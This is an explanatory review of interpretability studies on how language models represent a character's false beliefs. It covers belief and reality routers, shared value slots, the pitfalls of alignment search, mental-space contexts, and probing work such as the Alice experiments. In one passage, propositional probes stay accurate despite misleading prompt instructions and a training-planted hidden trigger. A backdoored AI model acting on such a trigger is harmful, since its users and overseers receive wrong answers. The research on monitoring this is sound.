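A model can also update a character's stated belief based on what the character sees later. The team gave GPT-4o-mini, whose internals it could not inspect, 80 texts that state Anna's belief about the cup's colour before someone repaints it. The model usually gave the new colour if Anna saw the repainting (91%) and the stated colour if she didn't (84%), so it was not simply naming the last colour mentioned. When the text restated her belief after a repainting she had seen, the model always went back to the stated colour.

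### One slot for beliefs and facts

The team next tested whether the subspace that controls answers about Anna's belief also affects answers about reality. They trained a subspace on "Anna thinks the cup is" and applied it to "In fact the cup is", then trained another on the second phrase and applied it to the first.

| Base model | Correct about Anna's belief | Correct about the cup | Transfer between the two questions |
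|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98% | 100% | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 97% | 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 90% | 97% | 0.87 |

The same subspace controls both answers about equally well. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this held at five layers between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through the network. It also held in the 14-billion-parameter model when the texts were about an object's material instead of its colour (0.94).

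If the shared subspace works for facts too, the overlap between stated and inferred beliefs isn't evidence that the model has a common representation for beliefs in particular. The team had described the two kinds of belief as roughly one representation. The simplest explanation for the overlap is that the slot encodes the colour itself, and that the network represents "blue" in much the same way wherever it appears.

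The paper describes the location of the swap as both the "answer token" and the "value token", and the difference affects how to interpret the result. If the swap happens where the model is about to answer, the slot may hold little more than the word the model is preparing to produce. If it happens at the colour word in the text, the slot holds information that the model still has to retrieve. The swap works at layers well before the end of the network, which suggests that the slot holds more than the prepared output, but training a subspace on colours and testing it on materials would better show how general the slot is.

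The stream at the colour word also contains information about the frame. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe on this stream classified with perfect accuracy, in layers 1 to 28, whether the colour came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. With shuffled labels, its accuracy was near chance. The probe's success isn't surprising, because "believes" or "In reality" comes just before the colour, and attention can carry that information over in the first layers. Swapping the eight directions of the value slot replaces the colour and apparently leaves the frame unchanged.

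The model may still use this frame information. To answer a question about Anna, it has to find the colour in the sentence about her belief, and a mark at that colour identifying its sentence would help. In the lookback, this mark could serve as the address. The team suggests that its router may be close to the pointer, but says it would have to test how the attention heads match the two before treating them as the same. Another test would be to swap the marks at "blue" and "red" while keeping the colours in place, much as Feng and Steinhardt swapped binding IDs. If the two answers also swapped, the separation of belief from reality would depend on the colour tokens as well as on the router.

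### Selecting the frame at the question

The team looked for the router at the last token of the question. Suppose the original text is the one about Anna's cup, and the question is "The cup is", which the model normally completes with "red". The donor is a separate text about someone's belief, with a different object and colour, such as a bowl that someone believes is green. Distributed alignment search then looks for directions at that last token that make the model complete the original question with the colour Anna believes the cup is.

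If the copied part contained the donor's colour, the model would answer "green". If it contained only an instruction to report a belief, the model would look up the belief in its own story and answer "blue". In all three model families, the answer was always the colour the character believed in the model's own story. Copying in the other direction, from a donor text about reality into a question about Anna's belief, changed the answer from "blue" to "red".

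As with the "beer" answer in CausalToM, the copied activation must have contained something that later layers applied to the original story.

The team found that the subspace that switches a model's answers to the character's belief is nearly perpendicular to the one that switches them to reality, so the two are not opposite ends of a single switch. Using either subspace in place of the other produced at most 28% of the normal effect in any Qwen model and essentially none in Mistral or OLMo-2. Before running Mistral and OLMo-2, the team had set 30% as the limit for calling the two subspaces separate.

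The router isn't tied to the word "believes" either. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced". This is consistent with the idea that the router encodes the kind of answer a question requires. The network has to represent a question about a belief differently in some way from a question about a fact, and copying that difference would turn one question into the other.

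The experiment does not show whether the router encodes whose belief the question is about. Each of these texts describes only one character's belief, so "report the belief" and "report Anna's belief" give the same colour. If Anna thought the cup was blue and Ben thought it was green, the model would also have to select the right person, perhaps using the character IDs that Prakash and colleagues found.

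### Removing the router

To test whether the models use the router when nobody interferes, the team ran them normally and removed it from the stream:

h′ = h − RRᵀh

There is no donor in this test. The formula sets the stream's values along the router's directions to zero and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Base model | Question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Belief | 95.6% | 0.0% |
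| OLMo-2-7B | Reality | 100% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Belief | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reality | 77% | 2% |

After the removal, the models tended to give the colour from the other frame, so they could still name a colour but had lost the distinction between the frames. Removing eight random directions instead, or the router for the other position, had little effect. The result is clearest in OLMo-2, because Qwen got many answers wrong even before the removal.

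The removal experiment is good evidence that the models depend on these directions in ordinary runs. It is weaker evidence about what each direction does, because removing a direction sets the value along it to zero, which may not be neutral. If belief questions normally have positive values along some direction and reality questions have values near zero, removing that direction makes belief questions resemble reality questions. Replacing the values with their average over both kinds of question would be a less disruptive test.

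### The default towards reality

Models usually give the true colour when the prompt doesn't mention anyone's belief. Every model completed "The cup is" with the colour from the sentence about reality in at least 75% of cases. A human reader would probably do the same, since a statement about a cup normally describes the cup itself unless it mentions someone's belief.

Models also tend to answer with what is true even when the question asks about beliefs. In some texts, Ben wrongly believes that the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model has to say what Anna thinks Ben thinks. With no examples to follow, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B got 9% of these right, and when it was wrong it typically gave the true colour. A model with three billion parameters scored 28%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two colours. The same model scored 94% when the text mentioned only one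 colour, but it could have done so by copying that colour.

Mistral's errors on Zhu and colleagues' stories also favoured the true state over the character's belief, but those stories mentioned the true state last, so a preference for recent words could explain the errors. The texts about the cup mention the states in random order, so recency can't explain a consistent bias towards the true one.

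When the reality router was removed, the models mostly switched from "red" to Anna's colour. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a model reports reality unless something directs it to a belief, since the answer should then have stayed "red". Either the model has to select reality too, or setting the values to zero pushed it towards the belief frame. In the Qwen models, the belief router can substitute slightly for the reality router, but the reality router can hardly substitute for the belief router. The team interprets this as a sign that reality has a special status, though Mistral and OLMo-2 don't show the same imbalance.

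### Mechanisms that the search could invent

All of these results depend on a search optimized to find subspaces that produce the expected result when swapped. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a search can mislead when it may transform the activations with any invertible function before the swap, instead of just choosing directions. The paper proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network that performs a task and any algorithm for that task, some such function makes the network appear to carry out the algorithm.

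A network's activations usually retain enough information to identify the exact input. A flexible enough function can use this information to compute the algorithm's answer, then put the network into a state that produces it. Researchers would then be crediting the network with a computation that the function performed.

Sutter and colleagues demonstrated the problem on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". Their flexible search found a near-perfect match between an algorithm that solves this task and language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The match largely disappeared on names that the search hadn't seen in training. Linear maps, which only rotate the activations, found a good match only as the model learned the task. But they sometimes gave more correct answers than the model itself,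 so they may also learn part of the task.

As safeguards, the belief study uses only linear subspaces and compares every effect with that of random subspaces. It also relies on patterns that the team thinks fitting alone would not produce, such as a subspace trained on beliefs that also controls facts. As a further safeguard, the team removes the router from normal runs.

The restriction to linear subspaces answers the theorem as stated. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends this restriction by arguing that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes such a variable non-linearly. But linear searches can also find mechanisms that the model doesn't use. In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues found one in which the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to determine whether the verb is singular or plural. English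 has no such rule, and the model doesn't follow one. The search had combined a direction that distinguishes men from women with an unrelated one that turns "is" into "are".

Their search was slightly more flexible than the one in the belief study. The ordinary kind of search fitted less well in their experiments, and they could prove that it has the same weakness only under stricter assumptions. A router of this type is still conceivable. It would combine a direction that distinguishes texts about beliefs from texts about facts with one that switches the answer to the other colour in the story. Since the colours vary from text to text, the second direction could represent "the other colour" but not a specific colour such as blue. The donor's colour is absent from the answers, but that doesn't rule out such a router.

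Comparing with random subspaces is a low bar as well. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend comparing a learned swap with a swap of the whole stream at the same place, because the whole swap shows what the network does without any training. They give a simple example of how the two can differ. Suppose the stream has only two numbers. The first differs between the original and the donor run but has no effect on the output, while the second controls the output but is the same in both runs:

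| | Change in first number | Change in second number | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole stream | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy only along the diagonal | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Copying the whole stream has no effect because the number that affects the output is the same in both runs. Copying only along the diagonal direction changes both numbers by half, which changes the output even though the network doesn't normally connect the two numbers. Makelov, Lange and colleagues had described this kind of illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Tanyel and Ayvaz found that distributed alignment search with a common training objective often changes the output more than copying the whole stream does. The belief study reports comparisons with random subspaces but not with whole-stream swaps.

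If a subspace works on a question it wasn't trained on, that is evidence against an accidental fit, because many accidental fits would fail on the new question. The separation of the two routers is weaker evidence, because two unrelated fits would also be unable to replace each other.

Removing the belief router from OLMo-2 reduced correct answers from 95.6% to none. This is the strongest safeguard against mistaking an artefact of the search for something the model uses. *Parasite Features* reports a contrasting case in Llama-3.1-8B, where a search found a subspace that seemed to hold the carried one in two-digit addition. Changing the subspace could turn the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 into 81, but removing it from normal runs lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed it. The much larger drop in OLMo-2 makes it very unlikely that the whole router is an artefact,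 although some of its eight directions might be.

### Few templates and a failed control

The study is a preprint, and its activation experiments cover models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Its texts come from a few templates with short names, simple objects and, nearly always, one of four colours as the answer. The team tested the subspaces on new items from the same templates, so we don't know whether the same directions would work in an ordinary story. Whole stories, such as those in BigToM, would be a harder test, especially since Prakash and colleagues found different subspaces for BigToM and their own texts.

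The main figures also make the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models look more reliable than they are. The team counted a result only if the model answered both kinds of question accurately enough, and these models met that standard just once across five samples of texts. The transfer between belief and reality was stable across the samples, at 0.81 to 0.92. The 14-billion-parameter model met the standard on all five.

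One control failed. Copying the belief router into a question that is already about a belief should change nothing, but in Qwen it partly disrupted the answers. The team traced this to donor texts that put the stream into slightly unnatural states. In Mistral, the control preserved the answer 66.7% of the time, compared with 63.3% for a random subspace, a difference too small to be informative. The main text describes the failure as limited to Qwen, but an appendix says the control fails on every model. The failure doesn't invalidate the removal results, which involve no donor, but it weakens the claim that the copied part contains only a frame.

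### A shared format and the two readings

If a slot holds beliefs and facts in the same form, the model doesn't keep the contents of beliefs in a separate format. This doesn't favour either bookkeeping or simulation, since a shared format would make sense for both.

The router is easier to explain as bookkeeping than as simulation. At the question, it determines which of two stored colours the model reports, much as SymbolicToM picks a graph before answering. But a simulator also has to take up someone's perspective before reasoning from it, and the router's selection could be that first step. The experiments don't test cases where the two accounts would predict different results, since the model only has to name a colour that the text has mentioned or that follows from who saw which painter. The researchers say their texts don't test whether the model can predict actions from beliefs.

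Control over the colour a model reports may not extend to its reasoning. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), by the same three authors, found that changing the reported colour can leave a conclusion based on that colour unchanged. That experiment didn't involve a character's belief, so it is still unclear whether the same would happen with Anna's.

A test could add a red plate to the text and ask whether the cup matches it. It does, but Anna would think it doesn't, although this isn't stated in the text. If copying the belief router into this question changed the answer from "yes" to "no", selecting Anna's frame would affect what the model infers as well as what it looks up. If the router could change only the colour the model names, it would only be choosing between two entries.

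## Whether beliefs are handled like paintings and hypotheticals

The router switches a model's answer between the colour Anna believes the cup to be and its real colour. The sentence "In the painting, the cup is blue" also gives a second colour to a cup that is red in reality, but it doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. If a model uses the same router in both cases, the router isn't specific to minds.

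### False photographs and false signs

Psychologists faced a similar question about three-year-olds, who usually fail false-belief tasks. The children may not understand beliefs, or they may have trouble with anything that represents the world differently from how it is now. *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task* (Zaitchik-Samet, 1989) tested this by replacing the belief with a photograph. In one of the puppet shows, Bert puts a rubber duck on a bed and takes a picture of it. Ernie then moves the duck to the bathtub. The experimenter holds up the photograph, with its back to the child, and asks where the duck is in the picture. The photograph is out of date, but the child doesn't need to understand beliefs to answer, so the task should be easy for children who only have trouble with beliefs.

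The photograph task was no easier for children than the belief task. In one experiment, four-year-olds answered 94% of the belief questions correctly but only 72% of the photograph questions. Zaitchik-Samet concluded that young children have a general problem with representations.

In the unpublished manuscript *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, Perner, Leekam and colleagues also found the belief and photograph tasks about equally hard on average, but often for different children. Of 66 children, 16 passed only the belief task and 12 only the photograph task, and the correlation between the two was just 0.15. In another experiment, with drawings, directing children's attention to the back of the picture raised correct answers from 53% to 94%. The researchers think that children who fail with pictures are confused about whether the question refers to the picture or to reality,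 while those who fail with beliefs don't understand that a person can misrepresent reality.

Leekam (2016), in *Social cognitive impairment and autism*, reviews a related objection. An old photograph correctly shows where the duck used to be, so it isn't false. A false belief is more like a signpost that still points to the playground after the ice-cream van has moved to the church. Children's scores on false signs correlate strongly with their scores on false beliefs, even after controlling for age and performance with photographs. Autistic children often do well with photographs but have trouble with both beliefs and signs. Comparing beliefs only with photographs could therefore make a general difficulty with misrepresentation look like a difficulty with understanding minds.

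Neuroscientists use the photograph comparison to locate brain regions involved in thinking about minds. For example, *Taking common ground into account* reports a large set of regions that are more active for false beliefs than for false photographs. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) applied the same comparison to 11 language models, using ten stories of each kind. The researchers selected the 1% of units, the individual numbers in the layers' outputs, that responded most strongly to beliefs relative to photographs, and set them to zero. This hurt performance on three false-belief benchmarks no more than removing random units did. Removing units selected by comparing hard with easy arithmetic hurt it more.

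The method also failed to find units that mattered specifically for mathematics, so the result may reflect the method's limits more than how models handle beliefs. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026), which used 100 newly generated stories for each condition, does report causal evidence for localized theory-of-mind units. Whether language models have such units is therefore unsettled.

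### Fauconnier's mental spaces

In Fauconnier's theory, phrases such as "in the portrait", "Anna believes", "yesterday" and "if things were different" each open a mental space, a partial scene in which things can have different properties from those they have in reality. A flower that is red in reality can be purple in a portrait. The two flowers remain linked, so a speaker can say "In the portrait, the red flower is purple", using the real colour to identify the flower before giving its colour in the portrait.

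Formal semantics, the logical study of meaning, treats these contexts as different because they allow different inferences. Suppose the vet is Tom's cousin. If the flask was in the vet's car yesterday, it was in Tom's cousin's car yesterday. But Anna may believe that the flask is in the vet's car without believing that it is in Tom's cousin's car, since she may not know that the vet is Tom's cousin. Fauconnier explains this with the general principles that govern reference from one space to another, and doesn't treat it as peculiar to belief.

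In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele and colleagues asked which of these accounts better describes a language model. They used short texts that give a cup one colour in reality and another in a painting, then mention the cup again. Besides paintings, they tested films, dreams, beliefs, reported speech, two kinds of past, hypotheticals and possibilities. Most experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B, which all have about three billion parameters. In Qwen, linear probes at the final "cup" recovered the real colour with 96% accuracy and the painted one with 94%.

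### Using one context's subspace on another

The team then used alignment search to find a subspace that controlled the colour in one context, such as a hypothetical, and applied it unchanged to others, such as a belief. They tested this on a smaller set of five contexts. The table gives the transfer on the same 0-to-1 scale as their study of belief and reality.

| Model | Average transfer | Range over three runs |
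|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 |

The team decided in advance to call the mechanism shared if transfer reached 0.7. Transfer in Qwen and Falcon3 only just reached that threshold. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred worst. A subspace trained on the past also worked on the future, a context the team added later.

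The experiments found little that was specific to belief. Probes trained to recognize one context worked best on related ones, as when a probe trained on belief was applied to reported speech, but belief was no further from hypotheticals than from other contexts. In Qwen2.5-14B, the similarity extended to inferred colours. A subspace trained on beliefs inferred from what a character saw had almost its full effect when the model had to derive the colours in a painting from other information. None of the texts tested replacing one description of a person with another, such as "the vet" with "Tom's cousin", so a difference could still appear there.

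The transfer may partly reflect the colour itself. A swap succeeds if the answer changes to the donor's colour, so a subspace could pass the test by carrying that colour, as the value slot does. When the team used a painting donor with a different colour, Qwen answered with the painted colour from its own text, so for paintings the subspace seems to select a context rather than carry a colour. The team doesn't report this control for transfer between contexts. Qwen's swap also takes place at layer 34 of 36, when its next word may be almost fixed. Falcon3 is better evidence because its swap takes place at layer 13 of 22.

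The models' small size is another problem. The same researchers found that Qwen2.5-3B could not reliably distinguish belief from reality, even with solved examples. A model that has trouble separating the colour Anna believes something to be from its real colour is poorly suited to testing whether belief is handled differently from paintings and hypotheticals.

The nine contexts also don't include anything like a false sign, which can be wrong about the present without involving a person's belief or speech. A painting or a hypothetical can differ from reality without being wrong about it. Only beliefs and reported speech involve claims about the present that can be wrong, and both involve people. "According to the label, the cup is blue" would be a closer comparison to a belief.

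### Late heads and the identity of the object

Steele and colleagues measured how much each attention head raised the score of each colour word, to see how the colours reach the output. A few late heads accounted for most of the increase, in layers 31–33 of Qwen's 36, 16–20 of Pythia's 32 and 19–21 of Falcon3's 22. In all three models, the eight main heads for the painted colour were all different from the eight for the real one. The heads for the non-real contexts overlapped only partly, and the overlap differed between models. These contexts therefore share a subspace and a range of layers, but not a fixed set of heads.

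The context combines with the object's identity by simple addition. The activation at an object's name is approximately

activation ≈ average + object + context

where "object" is a vector for the cup or the bowl, say, and "context" is a vector for reality or the painting. This sum accounts for 92% to 95% of the variation. A probe that distinguished painting from reality at "cup" also worked at "bowl", with 88% to 100% accuracy.

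Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs combine with countries in much the same way. However, the identity in this experiment belongs to the object, not the believer. The results don't show whether the context vector for Anna's belief is itself a sum of "belief" and "Anna", which one might expect if the model keeps separate records for Anna and Ben.

### Reporting a colour and drawing a conclusion from it

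Most of these experiments only require the model to name a colour. To study reasoning, the team added a rule: blue and green objects go to Anna, and red and brown ones go to Ben. If the cup is blue, the model should output "blue" when asked for the cup's colour and "Anna" when asked who gets it. Qwen2.5-3B applied the rule perfectly.

The team trained one subspace to change the colour the model named and another to change the recipient. Suppose they copy part of the activations from a text with a red cup into the model's run on a text with a blue cup. If the model used a single stored value both to name the colour and to apply the rule, changing that value should produce both "red" and "Ben".

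| Subspace trained on | Qwen: colour changes | Qwen: recipient changes | Falcon3: colour changes | Falcon3: recipient changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour | 100% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| The recipient | 32% | 100% | 29% | 100% |

With the first subspace, Qwen called the cup red but still gave it to Anna. With the second, it gave the cup to Ben and usually still called it blue. Steele and colleagues conclude that one subspace controls the value the model reports and the other controls the value it reasons with. The two subspaces point in largely different directions in both models.

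The separation is clear only in Qwen, and only in one direction. In Falcon3, changing the colour also changed the recipient about half the time. The 32% figure is hard to interpret without a random baseline for this task, although random subspaces changed 28% to 38% of answers in the tests of transfer between contexts. Each figure comes from a single run with one sorting rule, and Pythia couldn't apply the rule at all.

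It is also unclear whether the second subspace holds a second copy of the colour, which the model reasons from, or only the conclusion. If the rule comes before the colour in the text, the model can work out the recipient as soon as it reads "blue" and store that conclusion next to the colour. Changing the conclusion would then produce "Ben" and leave the colour alone. A donor text with the opposite rule, in which blue objects go to Ben, could distinguish these possibilities. Copying the subspace from a blue cup in that text should lead to "Anna" under the original rule if the subspace holds a colour, and to "Ben" if it holds the conclusion.

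The experiment also doesn't test whether a model can reason from Anna's beliefs, because Anna and Ben only receive objects and the text gives the cup a single colour. Researchers could test this by adding to the text that Anna knows the sorting rule and wrongly believes the cup is blue, then asking the model who she expects to get it.

Still, the result affects how to read the other studies. A swap that makes the model say that Anna believes "soup" instead of "tea" may not change what the model uses to predict her next action. Unchanged predictions wouldn't show that the model treats her belief as an isolated record, because Qwen's conclusion about an ordinary fact also stayed the same when the reported fact changed. A fair test of integration would make the same change to a fact and to a belief and compare how far the effects spread.

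### Contexts inside other contexts

One context can contain another, as in "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", which places a belief in the past. Steele and colleagues compared this past belief with Alice's present one, mostly in instruction-tuned models. In Qwen2.5-14B, a subspace for the colour word transferred between the two at 0.90 or above, so past and present beliefs use the same value slot. The routers at the question were separate, and each switched the answer to its own belief and had no effect on the other.

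The same pattern held for a painting of a photograph, a photograph of a painting, and a painting within a belief. The models had trouble with "might". Given "X might believe the cup is blue" and "X believes it is red", they often answered "red" both when asked what color X might believe the cup is and when asked what color X believes it is.

The separate routers are hard to reconcile with the claim of one mechanism for all contexts. A subspace trained on hypotheticals can change answers about beliefs, yet a router for past beliefs has no effect on present ones. The training may explain this, because a search that has to distinguish "used to believe" from "believes" will isolate what differs between them and may leave out what they share. For the same reason, the team can't tell whether the router for past beliefs contains separate parts for "past" and "belief".

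Second-order belief, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks about the cup, is the case most relevant to theory of mind. The appendices of *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* return to the texts in which Anna knows that Ben is wrong. Instruction tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on them from 9% to 94%. The base model already had the ability, since it reached 99% when prompted to work out Ben's belief first and then Anna's view of it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88% on these texts but only 57% to 65% on a version in which someone moves an object, where it mostly answered by position.

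A model can correctly answer the question about Anna's view of Ben by reporting what Ben thinks and ignoring Anna. A text with three colours prevents this. For example, the cup could be red, Ben could think it is green, and he could have convinced Anna that he thinks it is blue.

The team found such a text usable on only one model, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B. In that model, the routers for nested and first-order beliefs were separate, with no transfer in either direction. The evidence about the value slot comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where a subspace for first-order beliefs controlled second-order answers at 0.90 and the reverse transfer was 1.00. The team has not shown both halves of the mechanism in any single model and calls these results preliminary.

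The shared slot holds plain facts as well as beliefs, so sharing it may mean only that the model represents "blue" the same way at every level. The sharing has been described as first-order machinery applied recursively, but evidence of recursion would have to show the model using Ben's belief to work out what Anna thinks Ben believes.

### Filing or imagining

The case for bookkeeping is that a painting has no point of view to take up. If the model uses the same subspace to retrieve an object's colour in a painting, its colour yesterday and the colour Anna believes it is, the model seems to be selecting among labelled entries, and "Anna believes" is one more label. The children's errors with pictures also fit this description on Perner and colleagues' account, in which the child has to know which scene the question is about. When a text states Anna's belief outright, a model needs to do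 little more than identify the right scene, and it doesn't have to infer that she has misrepresented anything.

A simulation theorist can reply, following Goldman, that people use a single faculty of imagination in many contexts. Someone looking at a painting of a storm can work out that the sailors in it are wet, much as someone who imagines being in Anna's position can work out that she will pour herself some tea. On this view, a mechanism specific to belief would have been more surprising than one shared with paintings, so the overlap is not evidence against simulation.

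The reply removes an objection but provides no evidence for simulation. Imagining a storm is useful because one can reason about what follows from it. Steele and colleagues showed only a shared way of selecting which colour to report. Their rule task suggests that reporting and reasoning can be separate, but it doesn't test whether reasoning works the same way across contexts. If the subspace that changes a conclusion about a hypothetical cup also changed what Anna concludes from her false belief, the shared mechanism would look much more like imagination.

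## Whether a belief is represented when nobody asks about it

In most of the experiments on Noor, Bob and Carla, the text gives the model a cue to work out a belief. Noor's stories end with a statement about the pitcher, and Bob and Carla's stories follow an instruction to track what each character believes. Ordinary stories contain no such cues. If Anna's story simply continued, the model might start to represent her as expecting tea as soon as Tom refills the flask, only when the narrator mentions her again, or only when someone asks.

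### Looking for a model's knowledge and finding Alice's opinion

Some evidence comes from research on what a model itself knows, rather than on characters. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, tested unsupervised methods for finding this knowledge, in which nobody tells the probe during training which statements are true. The best-known method is contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and others had proposed.

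To apply it to film reviews, researchers write two versions of each text, one ending "It is positive" and the other "It is negative". They run both through the model and save the activations at the last token. From each vector they subtract the average for all texts with the same ending, and they rescale the result, so that the probe can't simply read off the last word. They then train a linear probe p, whose output lies between 0 and 1, to minimize

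[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

Here x⁺ and x⁻ are the adjusted activations for the two endings. The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term penalizes uncertain outputs. It is 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1, although the first term is zero in both cases. Burns and colleagues hoped that few properties besides truth would fit this pattern.

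Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the reviews. For example, it could track whether a review is longer than 100 words by outputting 1 for x⁺ and 0 for x⁻ on long reviews, and the reverse on short ones. The property the probe finds in practice therefore depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

One experiment added a bystander named Alice. The prompt introduces her as an expert on reviews whose answers everyone copies, then includes the review and a randomly chosen statement, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The question "What do you think?" follows, and the text ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

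The main results come from testing Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on IMDb film reviews. The unsupervised methods classified the reviews accurately when Alice was not in the prompt, but when she was, they accurately predicted her opinion and failed to classify the reviews. This was true of contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods, one that uses the first principal component and one that sorts the activations into two clusters.

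The team found much the same pattern in T5-11B and its instruction-tuned version, T5-FLAN-XXL, and on two other datasets: BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and DBpedia, where the task is to name a text's topic. With T5-FLAN-XXL, the team had to repeat Alice's opinion several times, and even then contrast-consistent search found it from only some random starting points.

### What the Alice probes could be detecting

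Alice's opinion was evidently still present in some form at the end of the text, although the question wasn't about her. But the prompt made her opinion useful for predicting the answer, because if everyone copies Alice, whoever says "I think it is" will probably agree with her.

The probe has to detect whether the ending of a text matches what Alice said. It can't just read the word in her opinion, because that word is the same in both versions of the text and the probe has to give them opposite outputs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may detect only this match, in which case it compares two words and doesn't track a person's opinion.

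Another of their experiments makes that explanation more plausible. They left Alice out and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. The methods then classified the reviews no better than chance, and many of the contrast-consistent probes predicted the added word with 100% accuracy. To do so, a probe has to detect a combination of the added word and the "positive" or "negative" before it, the kind of seemingly useless combination that Marks found in Llama-2. The added word doesn't reflect anyone's belief, so the success of the same method with Alice is weak evidence that the model represents her as believing something.

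The probes may track Alice's opinion, but the text states that opinion, so the model only has to carry "positive" from one sentence to the next, whereas it has to infer what Anna believes about the flask. Alice was also right about half the time because the team assigned her opinions at random, and the experiment wasn't designed to test mistaken beliefs specifically.

In another experiment, the model had to infer Alice's answer. The prompt describes her as an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company", and shows her naming the topics of texts correctly except when the topic is a company. It ends with a text she hasn't answered yet. In Chinchilla, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong topic for texts about companies, as Alice would, but remained accurate on other texts. The two simpler methods mostly gave the correct topic. In T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy stayed high with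 either prompt.

Here the model has inferred something about the last example that the text doesn't state. However, the last line begins "Alice says", so the model is predicting the words of a character who speaks. Alice isn't mistaken either, because she knows that the text is about a company and chooses to say something else. The probes that tracked her therefore detected what she would say, not what she believes.

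### Facts stored while the model reads

A different approach is to probe the model's representations of the words in the text itself. It goes back to a 2021 study by Li, Nye and Andreas, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. In the study's laboratory texts, an opening sentence describes the contents of several beakers, and later instructions change them. The researchers trained a probe to recover a beaker's final contents from the representations of the tokens that had first described it. This is possible because they used the encoders of T5 and BART, where, unlike in a model such as Llama, a token's representation can draw on words that come after it.

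In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) extended the idea to Tulu-2-13b, a model that reads from left to right. From a passage like "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", they wanted to recover the propositions WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). Each passage describes two people, giving each person's country, occupation and favourite food.

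They began with a separate probe for each category, such as names or occupations. The occupation probe has a vector for each occupation, which is the average activation for that occupation minus the average across all occupations. At each token, the probe outputs the occupation whose vector best fits the activation, or nothing if none fits well enough.

Next, the researchers linked each occupation to a person using the binding labels that Feng and Steinhardt had found earlier. They first moved the two people's labels to the midpoint between them, and did the same with the two attributes' labels, so that the model could only guess which attribute belonged to which person. Then they measured which pairs of small changes, one to a name and one to an attribute, made the model answer correctly again. These changes identify a small subspace in which "Greg" and "nurse" have similar activations and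 "Greg" and "physicist" do not. For each attribute, the method picks the name with the most similar activation in this subspace.

Feng and colleagues built the probes with simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations of those stories. They scored the results with the Jaccard index, which is the number of propositions in both the decoded set and the correct set, divided by the number in either. The probes' scores were within 10% of those from questioning the model directly.

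The probes also remained accurate when misleading instructions in the prompt, a hidden trigger planted during training, or gender stereotypes made the model's answers less accurate. The model's record of who does what was often right when its answers were wrong, so the record is more than preparation for the model's next words.

This is better evidence of persistence than the experiments with Alice, because the activations come from the passage and can't depend on a later question. Feng and colleagues used questions to find the binding subspace but don't need them to read the propositions.

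The model, though, stores a link between words that both appear in the text. Nobody in the passages is wrong, and nothing changes. If the method worked on Anna's flask, it would presumably link the flask to both tea and coffee, but it couldn't mark one of them as Anna's view. Like the links that Prakash and colleagues found at the word "beer", a record at the token "tea" can't include anything that happens later in the story.

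### Objects that move

To represent Anna's belief as false before anyone asks, the model also has to work out that the flask now holds coffee. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make such updates as they read. Its texts list the contents of seven boxes, then describe changes such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

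They trained three kinds of linear probe on the last token. The accuracies are for CodeLlama-13B and include only objects that the text mentions.

| Probe | What it has to determine | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Which box an object is in, if any | Below 0.3 | About 0.12 |
| Local | Whether an object is in the box that the last sentence names | Nearly 0.9 | About 0.5 |
| Mention | Whether the text has mentioned an object | High | Not stated |

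The model had collected the contents of the relevant box, but a linear probe found no up-to-date list for all seven boxes. Tang and colleagues also couldn't decode a box's new contents at the phrases that describe the changes. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant events in parallel once it is clear which box matters, instead of updating the boxes one event at a time.

The global probe is a demanding test because one vector would have to encode the location of every object. A story with one flask might be easier. But if a model hasn't yet computed what is in the flask, it probably hasn't computed that Anna is wrong about it. Failing to find her belief partway through the story might then show only that models delay updating all facts, including facts about what people believe.

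### Task representations that form just before they are needed

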